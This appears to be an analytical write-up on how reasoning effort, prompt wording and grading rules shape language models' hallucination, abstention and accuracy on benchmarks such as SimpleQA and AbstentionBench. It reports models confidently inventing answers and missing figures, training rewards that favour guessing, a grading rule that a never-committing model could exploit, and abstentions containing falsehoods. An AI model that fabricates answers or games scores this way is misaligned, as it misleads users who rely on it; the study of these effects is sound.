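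GPT-4.5's results show that a model that has learned enough facts can answer nearly every question without giving many false answers. Per 100 questions, it attempted 5 more than o3, got 19 more right and got 14 fewer wrong. Its error rate per question was still slightly higher than o1's 16% in April, but a larger share of its answers were correct, and it got 31 more questions right per 100. GPT-4.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right, which makes it look worse than o3 on that measure, because it rarely declined the few questions it couldn't answer.

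## Does longer reasoning add knowledge or only willingness to answer?

Comparing o1 with o3 can't separate knowledge from willingness to answer, because they are different models. Running one model at several levels of reasoning effort comes closer, because its stored knowledge stays the same. Apart from chance, any change in its answers comes from the amount of reasoning.

### One model at several effort levels

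Zhao and colleagues did this with 14 reasoning models on three closed-book tests. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions resemble ordinary web searches, while a FRAMES question may combine several facts. For example, one FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

Most models received a prompt to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of the questions under that prompt, so they received a different prompt that didn't mention abstaining.

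The method for lengthening the reasoning depended on the model. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, while Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the researchers added the word "Wait" each time the model would have ended its reasoning.

Longer reasoning rarely raised accuracy. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy on any test. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. The main exceptions were Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. At the smallest budget, they often reached the limit before they finished reasoning.

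Errors changed much more than accuracy did. The figures below are changes in the error rate per question on SimpleQA, from shorter to longer reasoning.

| Model | Change in error rate per question |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 points |
| o3-mini | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 points |

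A model whose errors rise by 25 points while its accuracy stays flat must be attempting about 25 more questions in every 100.

The published figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how many of its extra answers were right. At low effort, it got 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions right and 14.9% wrong. Nine more points of errors would bring the share wrong to about 24%. Its F-score stayed at around 52% throughout, which implies an accuracy of about 43% or 44% with the longest reasoning. GPT-5 therefore gave about 11 more answers per 100 questions, of which about 2 were right. Its error rate per answer rose from 26% to about 35%.

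### Following each question

Totals like these can hide changes in both directions, as they did for o1 and o3. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the grades question by question:

1. Ask the model the same question at two levels of reasoning.
2. Keep the questions where one response is wrong and the other isn't.
3. Check whether the response that isn't wrong is a right answer or an abstention.

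When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the other 5.0% were on questions it had answered correctly. On the other two tests, more than 85% of its new errors were on questions it had declined.

Likewise, models whose errors fell mostly began abstaining on questions they had answered wrongly, rather than recalling the right answer. On SimpleQA, 93.1% of the errors that Grok-3 mini stopped making became abstentions, and only 6.9% became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, 88.8% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions.

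The method leaves out questions that a model declined at low effort and got right at high effort, so the 95.0% doesn't mean that 95% of the extra answers were wrong. The figure also depends on how many questions the model got right at low effort, since a model with few right answers has few to lose. Some answers would also change if the researchers ran the model twice at the same effort, although chance is unlikely to explain a net rise of 25 points.

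### Confirmation bias in the reasoning text

To find out why gpt-oss-20b answered more, Zhao and colleagues read its reasoning. In one example, the model had to recall when a researcher received an honour from AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, it listed a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it began with "maybe in 2005", then referred to the person's CV and a list on the association's website, neither of which it could open. It later wrote that it was "fairly sure" and gave a wrong answer.

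Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They also found that on SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort, but 17.2% of the way through at high effort. After it appeared, it also came up more often at high effort.

The change in position is weaker evidence than it seems. The model's reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so a point 17.2% of the way through could come after about three times as many tokens as a point 45.7% of the way through at low effort. A longer text also has more room to repeat an answer. The example is better evidence that a guess can become a confident answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

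Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have answered more simply because a larger thinking budget let it finish reasoning. When asked for the amount of a bail bond with a budget of 256 thinking tokens, it ran out and replied "I don't know", so its abstention wasn't a considered judgement that it lacked the answer. At 512 tokens, it finished its reasoning and confidently gave a wrong amount.

### Why thinking can't supply a missing fact

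Some facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a pet's birthday, which no algorithm can work out from a photograph. If a model's training data contained nothing about a particular pet's birthday, longer reasoning would not improve its 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date.

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while thinking and R its final response. Then

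I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M),

where I(A; R) is the mutual information between A and R, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. The reasoning comes entirely from the model, and the response comes entirely from the reasoning. Each step can lose information about the right answer but can't add any. The same limit applies to sampling many answers and taking a vote, as long as the model has no outside source.

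A second result turns this into a limit on accuracy. If a question has m equally likely answers, then

chance of failing to give the right answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2)/log m.

If a model has no information about which of 365 dates is a person's birthday, the formula gives a failure rate of at least 88%. A blind guess is actually wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on how long the model reasons.

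This argument limits how many answers can be right, but not whether the model abstains or guesses. Suppose a model can't get more than 40% of a test right. If it attempts 60% of the questions, it gets at least 20% of the test wrong. If longer reasoning leads it to attempt 90%, it gets at least 50% wrong. Zhao and colleagues observed that many models attempt more questions after thinking longer. They can't derive this from the theorem, and they leave its cause to later work.

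The theorem also doesn't rule out that thinking helps a model retrieve information it has but doesn't recall at once. And most real facts are less arbitrary than a birthday, so a model that doesn't remember where someone was born may be able to narrow it down from the person's name and career.

### Where thinking does help

Zhao and colleagues found clear gains from a little thinking over none. The table shows their SimpleQA results for six models that can run with or without thinking. The last two columns are calculated from the others. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, "without" means the minimal effort setting, at which they produced no reasoning tokens on average.

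| Model | Thinking | Accuracy | Error rate per question | Attempt rate | Error rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | without | 20.1% | 24.5% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | with | 41.4% | 14.9% | 56% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | without | 15.0% | 82.4% | 97% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | with | 22.1% | 40.6% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | without | 12.6% | 29.1% | 42% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | with | 22.4% | 48.1% | 71% | 68% |
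| Claude Sonnet 4 | without | 23.0% | 37.5% | 61% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | with | 25.9% | 46.3% | 72% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | without | 3.8% | 77.1% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | with | 3.3% | 30.0% | 33% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | without | 4.0% | 48.6% | 53% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | with | 3.4% | 33.1% | 37% | 91% |

Greater willingness to answer can't fully explain why GPT-5 mini got more questions right with thinking. Without thinking, it declined fewer than 3 questions in 100. With thinking, it got 7 more per 100 right, so at least 4 of those must have been questions it had previously answered wrongly. Thinking helped it recall facts it already had but hadn't produced. With thinking, it also abstained far more often, and its error rate per question fell by half.

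GPT-5 improved even more. It attempted more questions, yet its answers were wrong half as often. A model that only became more willing to answer would normally get a larger share of its answers wrong, because the extra questions it attempted would be the ones it was least sure of.

The other models gained less. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly answered more questions, with about the same error rate per answer. The two Qwen models became more cautious without getting any more answers right, which suggests that they had little relevant knowledge to retrieve.

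These gains took only about 480 tokens of thinking for GPT-5 and 300 for GPT-5 mini. Thinking helped more on FRAMES, where a model may have learned each fact but still need to combine them. GPT-5's accuracy there rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. A model may need only a short time to retrieve or combine the facts it has, which would fit the finding that further effort adds little.

Longer reasoning also works better when the model can search. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its error rate per question from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points.

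Extra computation also doesn't always make a model answer more often. When the researchers sampled up to 15 separate answers and took the most common one, error rates fell for all five models tested, including an 8-point drop for GPT-5 mini. Most of the eliminated errors became abstentions (74% for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA), but for Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric, two-thirds became correct answers. Separate attempts can disagree, whereas a model working through a single long chain of thought can build on its own first guess.

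### Longer answers and more abstentions in HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) also found in *HALLUHARD* that the effect of reasoning depends on the model. They wrote short questions about obscure facts, little-known artworks and research papers, and things that don't exist. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with thinking than without, especially on the obscure items. DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often with thinking.

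Fan and colleagues suggest that "effective" thinking makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. That is hard to test unless we measure effectiveness by something other than the model's abstentions.

Their main benchmark requires models to give long answers with cited sources in three-turn conversations. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or doesn't support it. The table gives results for legal questions without web search. The last column is calculated from the other two.

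| Model and effort | Error rate per claim | Claims checked | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 1,267 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,454 | 651 |

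As on SimpleQA, GPT-5.2 improved most between no thinking and low effort. After that, its error rate rose and then fell again. Opus 4.5's error rate per claim hardly changed with effort, but it made 19% more false claims because there were more claims to check.

The true increase in false claims was probably larger, because Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims per response, or 1,500 in total, and the counts at high effort are close to that limit. The number of different sources that Opus cited rose by 46% between low and high effort. A model can therefore say more in long answers when it thinks longer, just as some models attempt more short questions when they do.

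### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so an extra attempt might succeed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on more than 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Others leave out necessary details, for example by asking how much of a drug to give a dog without stating its weight.

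They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. In each pair, the first is a reasoning model trained from the second, an ordinary model. The reasoning models abstained on these questions less often, by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When a problem lacked a necessary number, the models often made one up.

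This is stronger evidence of harm than a rise in attempts on SimpleQA, because more knowledge can't justify a definite answer to a question that lacks the information needed to answer it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit increased, the model's accuracy on answerable problems rose, while its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat in one set of mathematics problems and fell in another. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they changed its effort setting.

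The reasoning text often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, part of the failure lies in how models turn doubt into a response, and longer reasoning won't necessarily fix it.

Kirichenko and colleagues' grading differs from SimpleQA's. They count a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question, and their automatic grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time. So a 24% drop in abstention on their benchmark can't be converted into a specific change in a SimpleQA attempt rate.

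### What the training rewards

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is the reward used in training. They tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The first two stages, which teach the model to follow instructions and to produce responses that people prefer, generally increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks where software can check the result, reduced abstention.

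This kind of reward favors correct answers. If a model is never rewarded for saying that a question can't be answered, training gives it no incentive to learn when to say so. Kirichenko and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they didn't train a version with a different reward to test it.

Mohamadi and colleagues did vary the reward, and on competition mathematics a small penalty for wrong answers removed far more errors than correct answers. The results for TruthRL suggest that such a reward can also help with factual recall. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a model guess more, because developers can choose a reward that penalizes wrong guesses.

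### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Errors can also fall sharply between recent models while accuracy rises only slightly. In Artificial Analysis's comparison at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions it did not answer correctly. For GPT-6 Astra, that share was 51%, while its accuracy was 4 points higher.

The announcement doesn't give either model's accuracy, but an upper limit for Astra's can be estimated from other results. In a September table from Jackson and colleagues, the third-highest net score was 43, and Astra at maximum effort wasn't in the top three. Given its error rate of 51% among failed questions, its accuracy was at most about 62%. The table below assumes 60% for Astra, which implies 56% for Sol.

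| Per 100 questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Abstained or partly right | 4 | 20 |
| Error rate per answer | 42% | 25% |

On these figures, Astra gave half as many wrong answers as Sol and slightly more right ones. Even if Astra's accuracy were only 50%, its error rate per question would still be about half of Sol's.

The early 2026 figures from Jackson and colleagues imply that the error rate per question fell from 40% for Gemini 3 Pro to 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy barely changed.

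OpenAI's own hallucination figures for Sol and Astra agree on the direction but are less stable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that the 12.2% and 4.2% in the launch announcement had changed to 9.4% and 2% later that afternoon, and that OpenAI kept changing the metric afterward. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. The revision increased the drop from roughly threefold to nearly fivefold, so the figures no longer match OpenAI's separate statement that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own abilities.

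Astra could have made fewer errors simply because it thought less, since the maximum setting doesn't mean the same amount of thinking in both models. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol across all its tests, at 2.5 times the price per token, so Astra probably used about a third fewer tokens per task.

Astra's results at different effort levels make this explanation unlikely. On Artificial Analysis's current set of tests, it wrote 25.6 million tokens at "high" effort and 54.3 million at "max". Yet on AA-Omniscience in September, its net score was 44 at "high", 43 at the next level up and no more than 43 at "max". Doubling the thinking hardly changed the net score, while the change from Sol to Astra raised it by more than 20 points. The difference between the models must come mainly from how OpenAI trained them.

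### Effort levels within Claude Opus

A net score can stay level while right and wrong answers both increase, so it helps to look at them separately. Separate figures are available for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus at their highest settings, "xhigh" and "max". The Opus 5 figures come from an August table by Jackson and colleagues, and the Opus 5.5 figures come from the revised test by Artificial Analysis. The two tests use different questions, so the figures can be compared between settings of the same version but not between versions.

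| Model and effort | Accuracy | Net score | Error rate per question | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, xhigh | 60% | 35 | 25% | 85% |
| Opus 5, max | 61% | 37 | 24% | 85% |
| Opus 5.5, xhigh | 66% | at most 46 | at least 20% | at least 86% |
| Opus 5.5, max | at most 66% | 48 | at most 18% | at most 84% |

The last two columns come from subtracting the net score from accuracy. The attempt rates exclude partly right answers. The limits for Opus 5.5 follow from the firm's top-three lists, where xhigh is missing for net score and max is missing for accuracy.

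Extra effort made almost no difference for Opus 5, and rounding could account for much of the change. Opus 5.5, in contrast to gpt-oss-20b, attempted fewer questions with more effort, since it gave at least 2 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and no more right ones. Rounding could reduce the fall in errors to about 1 point, but Opus 5.5 would still have attempted slightly fewer questions with longer reasoning.

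## Does the attempt rate belong to the model or to the test?

Like reasoning effort, the prompt affects how often a model answers. One extra sentence can change the attempt rate by more than 60 points. The rate also depends on the grader's rules, which determine which responses count as attempts.

### "Only when you are sure" and "a guessing game"

Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer "only when you are sure". The research group Epoch AI instead encourages guessing. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page (2026), it tells models with each question that the test is "a guessing game" with no penalty for wrong answers, and asks for a single best guess.

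Epoch added this message in August 2026, after testing nine versions of it, and the question alone, on 12 models. With the question alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Across the models Epoch retested with the message, the average decline rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

Epoch reports only accuracy, which it finds easier to interpret than the F-score that SimpleQA Verified normally uses. It agrees that declining is better than answering wrongly, but its score gives no credit for declining. The best-guess message makes this choice easier to defend, because accuracy is a fairer measure of knowledge if every model answers nearly everything. When Haiku declined 82% of the questions, its accuracy couldn't have been above 18%, however much it knew.

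With almost no abstentions, the choice of denominator also matters little. But Epoch's results can't show how often a model makes up an answer when it is free to decline.

Zhao and colleagues had the opposite problem with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Their instruction led these two models to abstain more than 80% of the time, so the team replaced it with a separate prompt for each. GPT-5 mini's prompt only asked for the answer, while Sonnet's also told it to use all its thinking tokens. The attempt rates of these two models therefore aren't comparable with those of the other 12.

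The researchers also tested some of the other models without the instruction to answer only if sure. Qwen3-8B answered 30% of SimpleQA questions wrongly with the instruction and more than 90% without it. In both cases, about 90% or more of the answers it gave were wrong, so the instruction had mainly reduced how often it answered.

### One model, many attempt rates

GPT-5 mini has taken similar tests under several instructions. The error rates per answer below are calculated from the published figures.

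| Source | Instruction or setting | Attempt rate | Error rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Answer only when sure | under 20% | not reported |
| Kalai and colleagues | Question alone | 37% | 57% |
| Haas and colleagues | Default settings, SimpleQA Verified | 40% | 57% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Give the answer on its own line, low effort | 63% | 65% |
| Kalai and colleagues | Make a best guess if unsure | 98% | 78% |

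Some of these runs also differ in reasoning effort or in the questions asked. Kalai and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because their two runs used the same 4,326 questions and differed only in the instruction. They also tested o4-mini with both instructions.

| | GPT-5 mini, question alone | GPT-5 mini, best guess | o4-mini, question alone | o4-mini, best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 36.8% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
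| Error rate per question | 21% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| Error rate per answer | 57% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| Error rate among failed questions | 25% | 98% | 97% | 99% |

When the prompt contains only the question, GPT-5 mini looks much more reliable than o4-mini on all three error rates. When both models have to guess, the gap in their error rates per answer shrinks from 22 percentage points to 2, so nearly all of GPT-5 mini's advantage came from declining questions. People who ask a plain question still get that advantage, but it almost disappears if the prompt asks for a guess.

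The best-guess instruction barely affected o4-mini, which already answered almost everything and so had little room to answer more. The small effect therefore doesn't show that o4-mini ignores instructions about guessing.

Kalai and colleagues ran the same comparison on four larger models. The last column is based on the assumption that every model answered every question when told to guess.

| Model | Attempt rate, question alone | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, best guess | Error rate per answer, question alone | Error rate per answer, best guess |
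|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 71% | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 49% | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 37% | 46% | 45% | 54% |

Telling the models to guess raised Opus's accuracy by 9 points and the others' by at most 1. Opus's answers were slightly more reliable than those of GPT-5 and Grok 4 when it could choose which questions to answer, but slightly less reliable when it was told to guess. So the prompt can reverse a ranking even when the evaluator keeps the same denominator.

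### Do models react to wording in the same way?

The same wording changes some models' caution more than others', so evaluators can't apply one correction for the prompt to every model. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models retrieved evidence and added hints to the conversation. When the evidence was neutral, a confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 32 percentage points and gpt-oss's by 7. A user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's rate by 41 points but hardly changed Gemma's. Another model, Nemotron, almost never abstained, whichever hint was added.

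Many of the extra abstentions behind the 41-point rise may have come from the request itself rather than from greater caution in gpt-oss. The insistent user asked the model to confirm a claim, and when the model replied that it couldn't, the study counted the reply as an abstention.

Even the wording of the option to abstain can matter. *CLEAR* (2026) gave models multiple-choice medical questions and labeled that option "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". It describes the changes after adding "I don't know" as "inconsistent and frequently illogical".

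Models still behave somewhat consistently by default. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted about 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 attempted at least 97%. Small Claude models from 2024 also declined most SimpleQA questions. Developers seem to give their models a lasting tendency to answer or decline, but a prompt can override it in some models.

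### When does a response count as an attempt?

Whether a response counts as an attempt also depends on the grader. Under SimpleQA's grading prompt, a small change in wording can change the grade. In one of the prompt's examples, the question asks how many citations a paper has, and the correct answer is 120,000. "100k" is marked wrong, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted, because the grader treats them as neither confirming nor contradicting the answer.

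A model can avoid an error by being vague about a number, but not by saying it is unsure about a name. If it replies that Barack Obama's child may be called James and recommends checking, the response still counts as wrong.

SimpleQA is less clear about incomplete answers. Its written definitions would grade them as not attempted, but its grading prompt lists "Malia" as a wrong answer to a question about the names of Obama's children. The response counts as not attempted if the model adds that there are two children and it isn't sure of the other name. Wei and colleagues also report that the grader marked some people's answers wrong because they gave only the year when the question also asked for the month. A model that gives an incomplete answer may therefore have to say it is unsure to avoid being marked wrong.

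Haas and colleagues revised these rules for SimpleQA Verified. To find the weak points, they had the original grader mark each response ten times, with the model's randomness turned up, and read the responses whose grades varied most. Some of the disputes were about whether an answer was right, and others were about whether the model had answered at all. They made four main changes:

- Numerical questions now come with an acceptable range, which depends on the kind of number. Small counts must usually be exact, while very large quantities may be off by about 5%.
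- The grader considers only the part of a response that directly answers the question, and ignores extra information.
- A response that mentions several candidates gets a grade for the one it finally chooses. If it doesn't choose, it counts as not attempted.
- The prompt includes more examples of ways to avoid answering, such as saying that no information is available.

The table applies both sets of rules to the same responses.

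| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible pairs of names, one of them right, with no choice between them | Wrong | Not attempted |
| "8,333", where the answer is 8,282 | Wrong | Correct |
| "124k", where the answer is 120k | Correct | Wrong |
| "Around 100k", where the answer is 120k | Not attempted | Not attempted |

The third row follows from the new prompt's example range of 118k to 122k. The old rule required only the right number of significant figures, which allowed a wider margin for round numbers and almost none for exact ones.

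The rule about several candidates could greatly affect a model that often lists possibilities. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gives a single wrong answer to 30, lists candidates without choosing on 20, and says "I don't know" to 10. The figures below all come from these 100 responses.

| | Under SimpleQA's rules | Under SimpleQA Verified's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 90% | 70% |
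| Error rate per question | 50% | 30% |
| Error rate per answer | 56% | 43% |
| Error rate among failed questions | 83% | 50% |

Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent a model from benefiting by listing guesses in the hope that one was right. Under their rule, such a list earns no credit even if it includes the right answer, but it no longer counts as an error, as it did under the original rules when the grader followed them. A model that never commits to an answer can now avoid errors entirely.

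### Abstentions that contain falsehoods

An abstention isn't necessarily harmless, because it may contain a false statement. Haas and colleagues discuss a model that was asked how long a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. It replied that the show doesn't give an exact number of years. The reference answer is 7. The new grading prompt is meant to treat evasions like this as not attempted, but if the reference answer is right, the model made a false statement about the show.

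Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, looked directly for falsehoods in abstentions. They built a test from more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names, made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from "nuclear chemistry". They removed any that appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when or where it originated. Another model judged whether each response abstained, and any response that didn't counted as a hallucination.

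The researchers manually reviewed 64 of the abstentions. Of these, 23 (35.9%) made specific factual claims about related subjects, and 11 (17.2%) contained something false or invented. A model might correctly say that it doesn't recognise a term, then give false information about a similar one.

The sample is small, and even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 28%. Short factual questions may also prompt fewer such claims. But if 17% of GPT-5 mini's abstentions on SimpleQA contained a falsehood, the share of its responses with false information when given only the question would rise from 21% to about 32%. That would still be far below the 77% of questions it got wrong when told to guess.

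Other abstentions can mislead without stating a specific false fact. In one category that Jung and Gonen identify, the model declines to give a date or place but writes as if a nonexistent subject were real. The test counts this as a successful abstention, even though a reader could come to believe the subject exists.

Claim-by-claim scoring wouldn't necessarily catch these problems, since FActScore drops the abstentions it detects.

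The wording of the question mattered on this test too. The table shows how often four models failed to abstain on invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

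gpt-oss-20b did better than Llama when asked whether a term existed, but it was about 20 times as likely to go along with a question about where the term came from. A test with only one of these questions would give a very different picture of the two models. Gemma did worst on all four, so some differences between models do hold up when the question changes.

At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the last question fell to 44%, although more effort had made it answer more often on SimpleQA. The drop may not be entirely due to better judgement, because the figures leave out responses where the model never finished reasoning, which happened often at higher effort.

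Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models abstained most often on invented concepts, but they also tended to decline more questions about common, real ones. Their low failure rates may therefore come partly from a general tendency to decline questions, rather than from detecting unfamiliar concepts.

### Default settings or several instructions?

The best argument for testing models without special instructions is that such tests are closer to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Someone who asks Claude Haiku 4.5 a plain question will encounter its tendency to decline, which Epoch's current scores no longer reflect. Tests without special instructions also reflect how cautious the developer chose to make the model, which is part of what users get.

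A model has no single default setup. Consumer chatbots often come with hidden instructions and a search tool, while researchers usually test the model without either, through a developer interface. Companies that build on a model write their own prompts. AA-Omniscience isn't neutral either, since its prompt includes the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

Default results are the right evidence for how often a product misleads people, if the test matches how they use it. They are weak evidence that one model knows more than another, or that a model can't be made more careful. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, errors and abstentions together. This makes a single run much easier to interpret, but it doesn't show what the model would do if instructed differently.

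Running the test twice, once with the question alone and once with a request to guess, would settle more of these questions at a modest cost. About 9% of the extra answers GPT-5 mini gave when asked to guess were right, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 27% were right, assuming its other answers stayed the same and it guessed on everything it had declined. Opus was therefore giving up more right answers than GPT-5 mini for each error it avoided. Only some users would accept that trade, and they would need the results of both runs to see it.
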